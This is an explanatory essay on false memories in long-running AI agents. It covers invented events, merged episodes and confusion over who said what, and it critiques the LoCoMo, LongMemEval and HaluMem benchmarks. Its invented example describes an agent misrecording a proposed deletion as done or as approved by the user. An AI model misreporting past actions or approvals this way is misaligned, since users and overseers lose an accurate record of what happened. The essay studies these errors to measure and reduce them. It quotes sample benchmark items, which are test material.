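# False memories in long-running AI agents: invented events, merged episodes and confusion over who said what

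## How agents keep memories, and three ways the memories go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works over many steps, uses tools such as search engines and databases, and keeps records between sessions. It needs the records because the model retains nothing from a finished conversation. To use information from an earlier session, the model must have it in its context window, the text it reads before producing its next words. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, judges a single window far too small to hold what an agent has done and learned. An assistant that manages someone's affairs for a year, or a coding agent that works on one program for months, therefore keeps notes outside the window and reads some of them back later. These notes can record an event that never happened, merge two events, or attribute to the user something the agent said. An agent that reads a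 false note three weeks later may have nothing else in its window to check it against.

Much of the vocabulary for agent memory comes from the study of human memory. *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (2025) treats the context window as short-term memory and divides long-term memory into semantic memory (general facts), procedural memory (how to carry out a task) and episodic memory (particular past interactions). An invented conversation or an approval attributed to the wrong person or time is an error of episodic memory, because it concerns who said or did what, and when.

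### From a conversation to a stored memory

The agent keeps its notes in a memory store, usually a collection of short, dated text entries, perhaps with other data attached. A memory writer, often a language model itself, selects what to store and words the entries. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for errors in such systems, divides the work into four steps: extracting new memories from the dialogue, updating old ones, retrieving those relevant to a question, and answering it. A dialogue D passes through extraction E and updating U to give a store, M = U(E(D)). A question q then draws a selection R(M, q) from the store, and the model A composes the answer y = A(R(M, q), q). The model therefore answers from a selection of rewritten material, without access to the original conversation.

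Other works name the steps differently. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists formation, evolution and retrieval, while *Learning to Remember* (2026) also lists compression and forgetting. The timing varies too, with some systems updating long-term memory continuously and others only when a task ends.

In an invented example, a user named Maya asks an agent on 12 May why last night's data export failed, and tells it to change nothing. The agent calls a tool that reads the server log and returns one line: export stopped at 02:14, disk full on server B. The agent tells Maya this, adds that old backups have probably filled the disk, and proposes deleting them. Maya replies that she will ask Omar, who looks after the server, before anyone deletes anything. The session ends there. The agent's memory store already holds an entry from 14 April, when the export failed on server A because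 a password had expired. Maya approved a new password, the agent installed it, and the export ran.

A careful memory writer would record the May session roughly like this: "12 May: export stopped at 02:14, disk full on server B (server log). Agent guessed that old backups were the cause; nobody checked. Maya will ask Omar before any deletion." The entry has to leave out most of the session, and its meaning depends heavily on small choices of wording such as "guessed" and "will ask".

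The agent then updates its existing entries. If the April entry ends with "export now works", which is no longer true, the agent should delete those words. It should leave unchanged the rest of the entry, which describes a different failure on a different server. Many systems also consolidate at this stage, rewriting several entries into fewer or shorter ones.

On 2 June Maya asks what they decided about the backups. The system searches the store and may well return both entries, because both are about a failed export. The model reads them along with her question, then writes an answer. The right answer is that they decided nothing and that Maya was going to ask Omar.

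### An invented event, a merged episode, a misattribution

When this process goes wrong, the store might contain the entry "12 May: the agent deleted the old backups on server B and the export recovered," even though the agent only proposed the deletion and nobody carried it out. This is an invented event, or confabulation, meaning a record or report of something that did not happen.

Or the entry might read: "12 May: the export failed because the disk on server B was full; Maya approved the fix and the export ran again." Each detail is true, but the entry merges two episodes. The disk was full in May, while Maya's approval and the recovery happened in April. Merged episodes are an obvious hazard of consolidation, because combining two notes is useful when they describe the same event but creates a false memory when they describe two similar ones. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM-based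 Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* that fragments of memory can look alike but differ in important details. Systems also make the opposite mistake, treating several mentions of one thing as separate things.

In a misattribution, the agent credits a statement or an action to the wrong source. The user, the agent and a tool can each be mistaken for either of the other two, which makes six possible errors, and the May session contains an example of each.

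| True source | Credited source | The false entry | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | User | "Maya said that old backups had filled the disk." | A guess acquires a witness |
| Agent | Tool | "According to the log, old backups had filled the disk." | A guess passes for a measurement |
| User | Agent | "The agent advised asking Omar before any deletion." | The user's condition becomes advice, which the agent may drop |
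| User | Tool | "The server blocks deletions until Omar approves." | A person's wish becomes a technical limit |
| Tool | User | "Maya reported that the disk on server B was full." | A measurement becomes hearsay |
| Tool | Agent | "The agent suspected that the disk on server B was full." | A measurement becomes a guess |

The agent can also attribute a statement to a third party who didn't make it. For example, a memory entry may say that Omar forbade the deletion, when Maya set that condition and Omar has not yet heard about the matter. Some of these errors can do much more harm than others. An agent that mistakes its own proposal for Maya's wish may delete the backups, while one that mistakes the log line for its own suspicion will probably just read the log again.

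In one of Chen and colleagues' worked examples, a memory system stores the assistant's words as a fact about the user. The assistant congratulates the user and claims to remember that the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user replies by naming Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark. Chen and colleagues' formal scheme treats a dialogue as pairs of user and assistant messages, with no separate place for tool results, so it doesn't cover four of the six directions in the table.

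The three errors can be hard to tell apart in a given entry. If an entry wrongly records "12 May: Maya approved the deletion," the memory writer could have invented the approval, carried it over from April, merging two episodes, or credited the agent's proposal to Maya. Someone who grades the entry against the May session alone will call it invented, and would have to check the April session to see that it might be a merged episode.

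### Forgetting, stale facts, hallucination and lying

In *Misattribution, false recognition and the sins of memory*, Schacter and Dodson (2001) distinguish memories that are missing or inaccessible from memories that are present but wrong. The same distinction applies to agents. If the May entry leaves out Maya's condition, the agent has forgotten something but asserts nothing false, though the omission can do as much damage as a falsehood. Published error rates do not always separate the two. Chen and colleagues count omissions as "memory hallucinations" along with fabrications, errors and conflicts, so a high rate by their measure does not necessarily mean that a system invents much.

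An outdated entry was true when the agent wrote it, but the agent didn't update it when the facts changed. For example, "The disk on server B is full" becomes outdated when Omar clears the disk. It becomes a false memory only if the agent then reports that the disk was full on a later day when it was not.

Hallucination is a wider term than false memory, and researchers usually divide it into two kinds. A factuality hallucination conflicts with checkable facts about the world, such as the date of a battle, and can occur without a memory store. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the text the model was working from. False memories resemble this second kind, with the past sessions as the text, but an answer can match the memory store and still misreport those sessions. Suppose the store contains the false entry that Maya approved the deletion, and the agent repeats it on 2 June. A check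 that compares the answer only with the retrieved entries will pass it, even though Maya did not approve the deletion.

Confabulation differs from lying in that it involves no intent to deceive. Moscovitch (1995), in *Confabulation*, calls the human condition "honest lying". His patient HW, a 61-year-old man with widespread frontal lobe damage, said that he had been married for about four months, and then that he had four children, the eldest of them 32. When asked how this was possible, he laughed and said they were adopted. Moscovitch classes the four months as a primary confabulation, HW's honest answer to a question, and the adoptions as a secondary one, produced to reconcile the first falsehood with things he knew. Agents may produce secondary confabulations too. If an agent's memory falsely records that backups were deleted, and a log shows that the disk is still full, the agent might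 report that new files have filled it again.

Moscovitch also rejects the old theory that patients confabulate to cover gaps or to oblige the listener. He argues that the theory explains the adoptions but not why HW said four months in the first place, and that confabulation usually serves no purpose. Confabulations still tend to draw on the patient's own experience and current thoughts. When the story is coherent and commonplace, listeners can discover that it is false only by asking relatives or checking it against what the patient said on other occasions. These last two observations are useful for understanding agents, but the brain damage and anything about what the patient is aware of do not carry over.

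### How people work out where a memory came from

Psychologists have a theory of why such errors arise in healthy people. In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye introduced the term reality monitoring for the processes people use to distinguish what they perceived from what they thought or imagined. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) extended the idea to every judgement about where a memory came from, such as which of two friends told a joke or whether news came by radio or in print. In the table above, the four directions of confusion that involve the agent are failures of reality monitoring, while a mix-up between user and tool is a failure of source monitoring only.

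According to Johnson and Mitchell's encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring*, a memory carries no label that gives its source, so people infer the source from the memory's qualities. Memories of perceived events tend to have more sensory detail and a clearer time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the mental work that produced them. These differences hold only on average, so a vivid dream can be mistaken for a real event. People usually judge the source quickly, but sometimes they do it slowly and deliberately, as when someone clearly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party and then recalls that Frank was out of town that week. On this account, the same process produces both true and false memories.

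*Reality Monitoring* describes an early experiment by Johnson and John Bransford in which people heard a story about a spy who threw a secret document into the fireplace just in time. Many later claimed to have heard that the spy burned it. The story didn't say this, and the fire may not have been lit, but listeners inferred it as they listened and later mistook the inference for something they had heard. An agent makes the same sort of error when it turns "the agent proposed to delete the backups" into "the agent deleted the backups".

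Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring what is real*, directly tested how well people judge the source of a memory. They used familiar pairs of words, such as "Laurel and Hardy", with 45 adults. Sometimes the participants were given both words, and sometimes they had to supply the second themselves. Later they had to judge whether they had perceived the second word or imagined it, or whether the pair was new. They did worse with pairs presented through headphones than with pairs presented on a screen, and worse with pairs they had thought silently than with pairs they had spoken aloud. The first result fits the theory well, because a heard word resembles inner speech more closely than a printed word does.

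People merge episodes too. Mitchell and MacPherson (2017), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Source Memory*, describe "context borrowing", in which features of one real event become active while a person is dealing with a related one, and the two combine into a rich and convincing false memory. It is unclear whether this happens when people form the memory or when they recall it. The same is true of an agent's merged answer until someone checks its memory store. Schacter and Dodson discuss a similar mistake by a witness in the Oklahoma City bombing case, which they class as misattribution to the wrong episode. He remembered a stocky man with the bomber when the van was hired, and the police searched for a second suspect. The stocky man was real, but he had come to the shop the following day. For agents, it is useful to distinguish the wrong episode from the wrong speaker, since a memory entry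 can have one right and the other wrong.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the 1993 theory to agents in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*. They argue that most systems compress past interactions into flat, untyped text, which removes the cues that source monitoring needs and leaves the model to guess, when it answers, whether a retrieved sentence was an observation or an inference. After compression, Maya's statement, the log line and the agent's hunch all read alike. Similarly, people who imagine words in another speaker's voice are more likely to believe later that they heard them.

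The analogy fails in one respect that matters a great deal for measurement. A human memory, on this theory, never had a label. An agent's did. The chat format marks every message as the user's, the model's or a tool's, and the mark disappears only when the memory writer paraphrases. An operator can keep the transcript and give each entry its provenance, a record of who said the thing, when, and in which message. Jin and colleagues require every claim in their store to rest on at least one verbatim passage. With the transcript to hand, anyone can check whether Maya approved the deletion, a luxury that psychologists have mainly when they stage the events themselves. (It will not reveal whether the log was right about the disk.)

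People make some source errors more often than others. In a study by Garrison and colleagues, participants more often mistook an imagined word for a perceived one than the reverse. People who cannot remember a source also tend to choose the one that best fits the content. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of a reader who credits a left-wing opinion to a left-wing newspaper. No single false entry can show whether an agent's errors are random or lean toward what is typical, what the agent has already said, or a past in which it did well and had permission.

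## What LoCoMo and LongMemEval reveal about false memories

To find a pattern in an agent's errors, an examiner has to ask many questions about a history they can check. Developers of memory systems mostly rely on two public sets of such questions. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between pairs of friends. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name, built from chats between a user and an assistant. The best systems now score above 93% on both. These scores are weaker evidence about false memories than they seem, because most of the questions have an answer somewhere in the history, and an agent can often find it without knowing who said it.

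### Ten conversations between friends

Maharana and colleagues had a language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, play both friends in each LoCoMo conversation. Each character had a personality and a timeline of up to 25 linked events over six to twelve months. For example, a character who enrolled on a hotel management course in July might say how much they were enjoying it three months later. The characters kept notes on earlier sessions and sent each other pictures. Human annotators then changed nearly 15% of the turns and removed or replaced about 19% of the images, to get rid of contradictions and irrelevant pictures. The ten finished conversations average 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens (words or pieces of words).

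LoCoMo has 1,986 questions. Of these, 841 need a fact from one session, 282 need facts from several, 321 are about time, and 96 need some outside knowledge. The other 446 are adversarial, meaning that the conversation doesn't contain the answer and the system should say so.

In one session, Melanie tells Caroline about running a charity race for mental health last Saturday. An ordinary question asks what the race raised awareness for. A hypothetical trap question about the same passage is "Which cause did Caroline run for?" The correct answer is that the conversation doesn't mention Caroline running a race. A system that answers "mental health" has found the right passage but attributed Melanie's race to Caroline.

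Maharana and colleagues do not count how many of the 446 adversarial questions swap the speakers in this way. In discussing these questions, they report that models with long context windows were especially prone to assigning statements or events to the wrong speaker. Reading the adversarial score as a rate of misattribution would require counting the swaps in the data first, because a question about something neither friend mentioned tests for invention instead.

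For answerable questions, the scorer compares the words of the answer with those of a reference. Precision P is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). This measure ignores word order, so "Nate invited Joanna" earns full marks against the reference "Joanna invited Nate". Word order matters less here because most reference answers are short phrases, but a test of speaker confusion still has to put the speaker in the question. For adversarial questions, a reply such as "no information available" earns the point, as Kyrkewood (2026) explains in *The Sleeping Agent*, a study of compressed conversation histories.

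### A model that did well by declining

Developers have since replaced all the models in the 2024 results, but the results show how easy it is to misread an adversarial score. The table gives some of the figures from the conference version of Maharana and colleagues' paper, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who answered | Context window (tokens) | Questions on one session | Adversarial questions | All questions |
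|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 95.1 | 89.4 | 87.9 |
| gpt-4-turbo | 128K | 72.3 | 15.7 | 51.6 |
| claude-3-sonnet | 200K | 70.7 | 2.5 | 42.8 |
| gemini-1.0-pro | 1M | 62.4 | 5.2 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 16K | 52.6 | 14.8 | 35.9 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4K | 23.8 | 34.8 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 4K | 20.8 | 15.7 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 4K | 17.0 | 80.0 | 30.1 |

Llama-3-70B comes close to the human score on the traps, but it scored only between 12 and 17 on the four kinds of answerable question. If it were excellent at tracking who said what, it would have done better on those. Its context window held only about a quarter of an average conversation, and it probably declined to answer very often, which was wrong for most questions but right for every trap. The short window does not fully explain the result, because Llama-2-70b-chat had the same window and scored 15.7 on the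 traps. The two models probably also differed in how readily they declined to answer.

A program that ignored the conversation and always replied "no information available" would get all 446 trick questions right and the other 1,540 questions wrong. Its overall score would be 22.5%, which is higher than Llama-2-70b-chat's.

The results for gpt-3.5-turbo show the opposite pattern. As its window grew from 4K to 8K, 12K and 16K, its adversarial score fell from 34.8 to 28.7, 21.5 and 14.8, while its scores on most answerable questions rose. In a related experiment, the same model received only the turns that a search system had retrieved. With five turns, the search found the marked evidence for 43.9% of the adversarial questions and the model scored 21.5. With fifty turns, the figures were 72.5% and 9.9. The marked evidence for an adversarial question is presumably the passage about the other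 friend, so the model did worse when the search retrieved that passage more often, as one would expect if it recognised the topic but failed to check the name.

However, the numbers would be the same if more text only made the model less likely to decline to answer. Maharana and colleagues conclude that long contexts easily mislead models into hallucinating, and they may be right, but trick questions alone cannot separate the two explanations.

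The remedy is to pair every trap with a similar question that can be answered. For example, the trap "Which cause did Caroline run for?" goes with "Which cause did Melanie run for?", and the system earns a point only if it declines the first and answers the second correctly. A system that always declines, or never does, scores zero. Suppose a system cannot tell the friends apart and declines with probability *p* whichever name it sees. It passes the trap with probability *p* and the paired question with probability at most 1 − *p*, so if the two replies are independent, it passes both with probability at most *p*(1 − *p*), which cannot exceed 25%.

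### Five ways to get a summary wrong

Another LoCoMo task shows false memories more plainly. The model summarises what happened in the characters' lives over a given period, and a scorer breaks the summary into single facts and compares them with the timeline the conversation was based on. Maharana and colleagues also read the summaries and found five types of error. Their examples all come from gpt-3.5-turbo.

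| Type of error | In the conversation or timeline | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Joanna enters her third screenplay, about loss, identity and connection, in a film contest | Joanna enters a recent screenplay in a film contest |
| Hallucination | Nate's gaming party went well and the guests want another next month. He also made vegan ice cream | Nate's vegan ice cream was a great success, and people want it again next month |
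| Misunderstood cue | Nate says, not very seriously, that he might write a drama too | Nate is considering writing a drama |
| Wrong speaker | Nate invites Joanna to try his lactose-free ice cream | Joanna invites Nate to try her dairy-free ice cream |
| Wrong emphasis | Nate greets Joanna and asks how she has been | The greeting appears as an event in their lives |

The ice cream that everyone wanted again is a merged episode, although Maharana and colleagues label it a "hallucination". They use that label both for details that appear nowhere in the conversation and for details that belong to a different event in the same session. To find out whether a system invents details or merges events, a researcher would have to sort these cases again. The misunderstood joke is a milder sort of false memory, because the words and the speaker are correct but the joke is recorded as something the speaker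 meant seriously.

The missing details and the greeting are not false, so the scores do not measure false memories alone. In gpt-4-turbo's summaries, the best in the test, 51.9% of the facts matched the timeline. The other 48% can include true but trivial facts that the timeline omits, so that figure does not measure how much the model made up. The summaries show that models merge events and swap speakers, but not how often, because there are no published counts for the five types.

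### What the assistant said, and what nobody said

In LoCoMo, the system under test reads a conversation between two other people. Wu and colleagues designed LongMemEval to be closer to the way people use assistants. They listed 164 attributes of a user's life, from commuting to aquarium keeping, and had a language model write background stories about them and propose questions. Human experts kept roughly 5% of the about 1,000 questions proposed for each question type, and rewrote many of those.

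The researchers then put the facts needed for an answer into chats about something else. A simulated user who has to reveal that she bought a car last month might ask for help with car insurance and mention the purchase in passing. Annotators edited about 70% of these chats by hand. The researchers then mixed these chats with unrelated ones, half simulated and half from public collections. The shorter version, LongMemEval-S, has about 115,000 tokens of history for each question. The longer one has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

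Two of the seven question types are relevant to false memories, and one of them concerns what the assistant said. In the published example, the user asks which restaurant would be best for a romantic dinner, and the assistant recommends Roscioli. Much later, the user asks to be reminded of the romantic restaurant in Rome that the assistant recommended, and the system should answer "Roscioli".

Scores on these questions vary widely. In *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a dozen memory systems with a plain search over the original transcript, using GPT-4.1-mini to write the answers. Two of the systems, MemU and Mem0, scored 19.64% and 26.78%, which fits 11 and 15 right answers out of 56. Plain search scored 98.21%, and GPT-4.1-mini scored nearly the same when it read the entire history. The model could evidently answer the questions when it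 was given the relevant text, so MemU and Mem0 must have lost the information before it reached the model. Both did much better on facts that the user had stated, scoring 67.14% and 82.86%.

This is forgetting, and the benchmark measures it well. But an agent that keeps no record of its own suggestions is also less likely to recognise one as its own later, when the user repeats it or it appears in an unattributed note.

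However, a high score doesn't show that a system attributes statements correctly, because the question already states the source. A store might record the assistant's recommendation as the user's preference: "The user's favourite restaurant in Rome is Roscioli." That entry would still yield the right answer. The examiner would have to ask who brought up Roscioli to catch the error.

To make the abstention questions, Wu and colleagues took 30 questions of other types and gave each a false premise. In their example, the user has mentioned a 10-gallon tank with a betta called Bubbles in it and a 20-gallon tank that she was decorating. The question is how many fish she has in her 30-gallon tank, and the right reply is that she never mentioned having one. An agent that replies "one" may have moved Bubbles into the wrong tank, which would be a merger, while an agent that replies "twelve" has probably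 made the number up, but both replies score zero.

Thirty questions is also a very small sample. Each is worth 3.3 percentage points, and a system that would decline 80% of such questions in the long run could easily score 67% or 93% here. The marking adds some noise because GPT-4o judges the answers. Wu and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts. They matched in all 60 cases on questions about what the assistant said. On abstention questions, they matched in 29 of 30 cases when GPT-4o had written the answers, and in 27 of 30 when a small Llama model had.

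The judge's instructions leave a bigger gap. For most question types, they tell it to accept a response that contains the correct answer, but they don't tell it to reject one that also adds something false. "You chose Roscioli and had dinner there in May" contains the correct answer, so a judge that followed its instructions to the letter would pass it even though the dinner was invented. For questions about facts that have changed, the instructions explicitly allow old information to appear beside the new. That is reasonable in a test of whether a system knows the latest fact, but the resulting score is a poor measure of how much false information the responses also contain.

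The most direct evidence of damaged memories in this work comes from a small manual study. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues typed short histories of three to six sessions into two commercial assistants, ChatGPT and Coze, and then asked 97 questions. GPT-4o answered 91.84% correctly when it read the history directly and 57.73% when it worked through ChatGPT's memory. Coze often failed to record facts. ChatGPT generally recorded them at once but often altered them in later sessions as it compressed its notes. The researchers describe the result as lost information and do not say how often an altered note had become false. They left out questions about what the assistant had said, because neither product remembered its own statements, and abstention questions, which they had not yet written.

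### The questions that later papers leave out

The traps are the part of LoCoMo that directly tests for speaker confusion, but most of the recent papers examined here omit them. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, evaluated their memory system on 1,540 questions in four categories, which is the number left when the 446 traps are removed from the full 1,986. Bao and colleagues used the same 1,540 and reported results for their own method and twelve other systems in the same four categories. The main LoCoMo table of Ji, Li and Hooi (2026), in *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved*, has no adversarial column, and Kyrkewood also excluded the traps from the main results. This is a sample of only five papers, one of which keeps the traps, but conventions like this tend to persist because researchers compare new systems with published scores.

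Kyrkewood at least gives a good reason for leaving out the traps. One method in the study cut off most of the conversation, keeping only the opening session and the most recent text. It answered 17.1% of the ordinary questions correctly but scored between 72% and 86% on the traps, depending on the conversation. The less a system remembered, the better it did on the traps, so Kyrkewood concluded that they measure how much text a system has kept rather than the quality of its memory. The Llama-3 result showed the same pattern two years earlier with an older model. But leaving out the traps removes the only questions on which a wrong name changes the right answer from a fact to a refusal. Pairing each trap with an answerable twin would have addressed the objection without dropping the traps.

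*MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a study of hidden ownership marks in agent memories, kept the adversarial questions. In tests without the marks, using a memory system called A-MEM, the scores on these questions were 0.129 for Qwen3.6-flash, 0.052 for GLM-5 and 0.146 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on a scale from 0 to 1. Taken at face value, these scores mean that recent models are fooled about as often as the models of 2024 were.

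I would not lean hard on that comparison.

Zhang and colleagues report word-overlap scores for the trap questions, as they do for every other question, whereas the original rule awards a point for declining to answer. A low score may therefore reflect either a false memory or a refusal in unexpected words. Readers can't treat 0.052 as a 95% failure rate without knowing which reply counted as correct.

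Current abstention scores on LongMemEval are equally hard to find. Zhu and Wu report 478 correct answers out of 500 (95.60%) but give no separate figure for abstention. Any number of their system's 22 errors could be among the 30 abstention questions, so its abstention score could be anywhere from 27% to 100%. Zhu and Wu argue that their design rules out fabrication because the system may cite only records it has opened and must decline if it cannot support an answer. Their LongMemEval total barely tests that claim, and their LoCoMo score cannot test it, since every question in their LoCoMo set has an answer. Bao and colleagues give scores for six question types but not for abstention. The main LongMemEval table of Ji and colleagues omits both abstention and the questions about what the assistant said.

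### Errors in the answer key

Even on the 1,540 answerable questions, LoCoMo scores are less reliable near the top of the scale. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) identifies 99 questions (6.4%) with wrong official answers. One answer specifies a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the speaker mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. The car's model name comes from a search term used to find the picture, and memory systems are never given that term. Another answer gets the date of "last Saturday" wrong by a day.

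In 24 of the 99 cases, about 1.6% of the question set, the answer key credits a statement to the wrong speaker. On these questions, a system that correctly tracks which friend said what will be marked wrong, while one that makes the same mistake as the key will be marked right. These questions are few, but they test the ability that a study of misattribution would measure.

If a system answered every question truthfully and the judge followed the answer key, it would get 1,540 − 99 = 1,441 questions right, or 93.57%. This ceiling also applies to Zhu and Wu's result, because they used the same number of questions in the same four categories. The best score in their comparison of models is 93.57%, exactly equal to the ceiling. Their headline score is 93.60%, but no whole number of right answers out of 1,540 gives that percentage, so it is probably the same result after rounding.

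A system can get 1,441 answers right, the number of questions the audit did not dispute, without remembering perfectly, because it can miss some sound questions and gain points on faulty ones. Bao and colleagues report 93.70% on the 1,540 questions, or 1,443 right answers. If the audit is correct, at least two of those answers must have matched a wrong official answer. At this level, a higher score may mean closer agreement with the benchmark's mistakes. The gap between Zhu and Wu's system and the next one in their table is 1.10 percentage points, or about 17 questions, far fewer than the 99 in dispute.

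The judge is another reason to doubt the scores. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong answer on the right topic for each of the 1,540 questions and had gpt-4o-mini grade them using the instructions from published evaluations. It accepted 62.81% of them. It mostly failed on vague answers that named the topic but gave none of the details. It rejected about 89% of answers with a specific error, such as a wrong name or date.

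A rough calculation shows how much this can inflate a score. Let *a* be the true share of right answers and *f* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. If the judge accepts every right answer, the reported score is *s* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*f*, so *a* = (*s* − *f*)/(1 − *f*). For a reported 93.57%, the true share is about 93% if the wrong answers are specific (*f* = 0.11) and about 83% if they resemble the whole audit sample (*f* = 0.628). The calculation ignores the faulty answer key, and other judges may be stricter. Kyrkewood used Claude Haiku, which agreed with a human on 57 of 60 answers and was too strict on the other three. The 11% figure is more relevant to false memories, because an invented event or a wrong speaker is usually a specific error. That rate is still large compared with the differences between leading systems.

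### Tools, actions and the direction of errors

LoCoMo and LongMemEval include no tool results, so they can't test four of the six confusions between user, agent and tool. An agent could get full marks on both and still report its own guess as something it read in a server log.

LongMemEval does not properly cover the remaining two, between user and agent, because the system under test did not write the assistant's side of the history. Another model or a public chat collection supplied it. These histories therefore cannot show whether agents confuse their own words with a user's more or less often than they confuse two strangers' words. The agent also has not sent any messages, changed any files or asked for permission, so the benchmark cannot test whether it would misremember an action it only proposed as one it had taken.

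A system tested on LongMemEval-S may not even have a memory store. Penfield Labs objects that the benchmark's 115,000 tokens fit into the context window of most current models, which can read the whole transcript without using stored notes. In that case nothing rewrites the history, so the errors that rewriting causes cannot occur. The version with 1.5 million tokens is less open to this objection. Chen and colleagues' HaluMem checks the stored entries as well as the final answers.

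Both benchmarks also score each reply only for correctness, which hides the direction of the errors. Two agents that each get 20 questions wrong receive the same score, even if one makes mistakes of every sort and the other always misremembers the user as having agreed with it. A researcher who saved the wrong replies could sort them afterwards, and could use LoCoMo's speaker swaps to count how often a model attributes one speaker's actions to the other. But those questions are about two other people, such as whether Caroline or Melanie ran a race, so they can't show whether a model tends to misremember users as agreeing with it.

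The benchmarks lack questions that require the agent to work out who said what. In Maya's case, a LongMemEval-style question would be "What did you suggest doing about the backups?", but that wording reveals that the suggestion was the agent's own. If the question were "Did Maya approve the deletion?", the agent would have to work out for itself who had suggested it. The test would also need sessions in which she did approve, since otherwise an agent could pass by always saying no.

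## Finding the step at which a false memory arises

Suppose that on 2 June the agent wrongly tells Maya she approved the deletion of the backups. The answer alone doesn't show what caused the error. The memory writer may have put a false approval into the May entry, or a later update may have copied the approval from April into a correct May entry. Both entries may still be correct, but the search may have returned only the April one. Or the model may have had the correct May entry in its context window and still answered wrongly. A better search would help if the May entry never reached the model, but not if the entry itself is false.

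A correct answer proves little about the store either, because a false entry does no visible harm until a question triggers its retrieval. In the notation used earlier, y = A(R(M, q), q), an examiner cannot tell from a score for y whether extraction, updating or answering failed, and so has to inspect M itself. Chen and colleagues built HaluMem for this reason.

### Read the store first, ask questions later

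1. Give the agent one session, wait until it has finished writing, and save a copy of the store.
2. Check every new entry against the transcript to find falsehoods, and the transcript against the entries to find omissions.
3. Compare every entry that changed with its previous version.
4. Only then ask questions about the history so far. Save the entries that the search returned along with each answer.
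5. Go on to the next session.

The saved copies then show where each error began.

| The relevant entry in the store | What the search returned | Step at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing from the start | – | Writing |
| Right at first, wrong after a later session | – | Updating |
| Right | Other entries only | Retrieval |
| Right | The right entry | Answering |

Copying the agent's memory before questioning it protects the evidence, because an agent that answers wrongly may store its own answer. Without the earlier copy, nobody can tell whether the false entry caused the answer or came from it.

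The transcript in the second step has to include all the earlier sessions. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, checked 400 unedited memory entries that language models had written from LoCoMo and HaluMem conversations. The passages that the memory writer had cited as evidence were not enough to support 42.5% of the LoCoMo entries and 51.0% of the HaluMem ones. When Liu and Zhao added up to 12 passages retrieved from the conversation that preceded each entry, they found support for about 60% of the doubtful entries, so checking only the citations would have counted more than a hundred sound memories as false.

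Checking an entry only against its citations can also miss an error. One entry records that Tim has been learning the violin for about four months. Tim had said that he was learning the violin and, elsewhere, that he had been playing the piano again for about four months, and the entry merged the two statements. It passed when Liu and Zhao checked it against its citations but failed when they checked it against the wider history.

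### What HaluMem counts

Comparing thousands of memory entries with a transcript by hand is slow, so Chen and colleagues wrote the correct memories first and the conversations afterwards. They invented 20 users, each with a profile, a career, changing tastes and a timeline of events. They used the timelines to produce "memory points", the facts that a good system should store after each session, and then dialogues that reveal those facts. The medium set has 14,948 memory points, 3,467 questions and about 160,000 tokens of dialogue per user. The long set keeps the same facts and questions but pads each history to about a million tokens with irrelevant exchanges about general knowledge and mathematics. Eight annotators checked 700 sessions of the medium set and judged 95.70% of the material correct.

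The conversations also contain 2,648 distractors, in which the assistant mentions something false that resembles a true memory and the user says nothing about it. A system that stores the claim as a fact about the user makes the same misattribution as in the earlier example, where the agent's guess became Maya's statement.

GPT-4o compares the store with the reference after each session that has memory points. It gives each stored entry a mark *s*: full marks if the dialogue supports every detail, half if it supports only some, and zero if it supports none. For *N* stored entries and *D* distractors, of which the system ignored *I*, the two main measures are:

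memory accuracy = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*

false memory resistance = *I* / *D*

Recall is the share of the memory points that the system stored correctly. When GPT-4o grades recall, it is instructed to ignore extra entries and, if entries conflict, to score the best one. A store with one entry saying that Maya approved the deletion and another saying that she didn't would therefore get full marks for recall.

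Chen and colleagues tested six systems but could measure extraction in only five, because Zep offers no way to list everything it stored from a session. The highest memory accuracy among the five on either set was 61.86%, for the version of Mem0 that links its memories in a graph. If a half-supported entry counts as 0.5, as it does in Chen and colleagues' scoring of recall, anywhere from 38% to 76% of that version's entries could contain at least one unsupported detail, and some of those entries may be partly correct rather than wholly invented. The marks for individual entries could show the exact share, but the published accuracy figure can't.

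The errors are concentrated in entries on subjects outside the list of memory points. Chen and colleagues also give the accuracy of entries on listed subjects, which was between 86% and 92% on the medium set. Mem0 wrote 16,291 entries there. The 10,556 on listed subjects averaged 86.26%, so the other 5,735 must have averaged about 14% to bring the overall average down to 60.86%. The same calculation gives between 4% and 15% for the other four systems. GPT-4o thus judged most of what the systems recorded beyond the things worth remembering to be wrong. It may have been harsh on anything missing from its list, so someone should read a few hundred of those extra entries.

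### Why a forgetful system looks careful

MemOS resisted 44.94% of the distractors on the medium set and 28.85% of the same distractors on the long set, so it stored about 1,460 false claims from the medium set and 1,880 from the long one. The padding in the long set seems to have made MemOS store more of everything, since its store grew from about 72,000 entries to 99,000 although the users revealed no new facts.

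Mem0's resistance instead rose from 56.80% to 87.65%, among the highest figures in the study. But a system that stored nothing would have a resistance of 100%, and Mem0 wrote only 2,433 entries on the long set and recalled 3.23% of the true memories.

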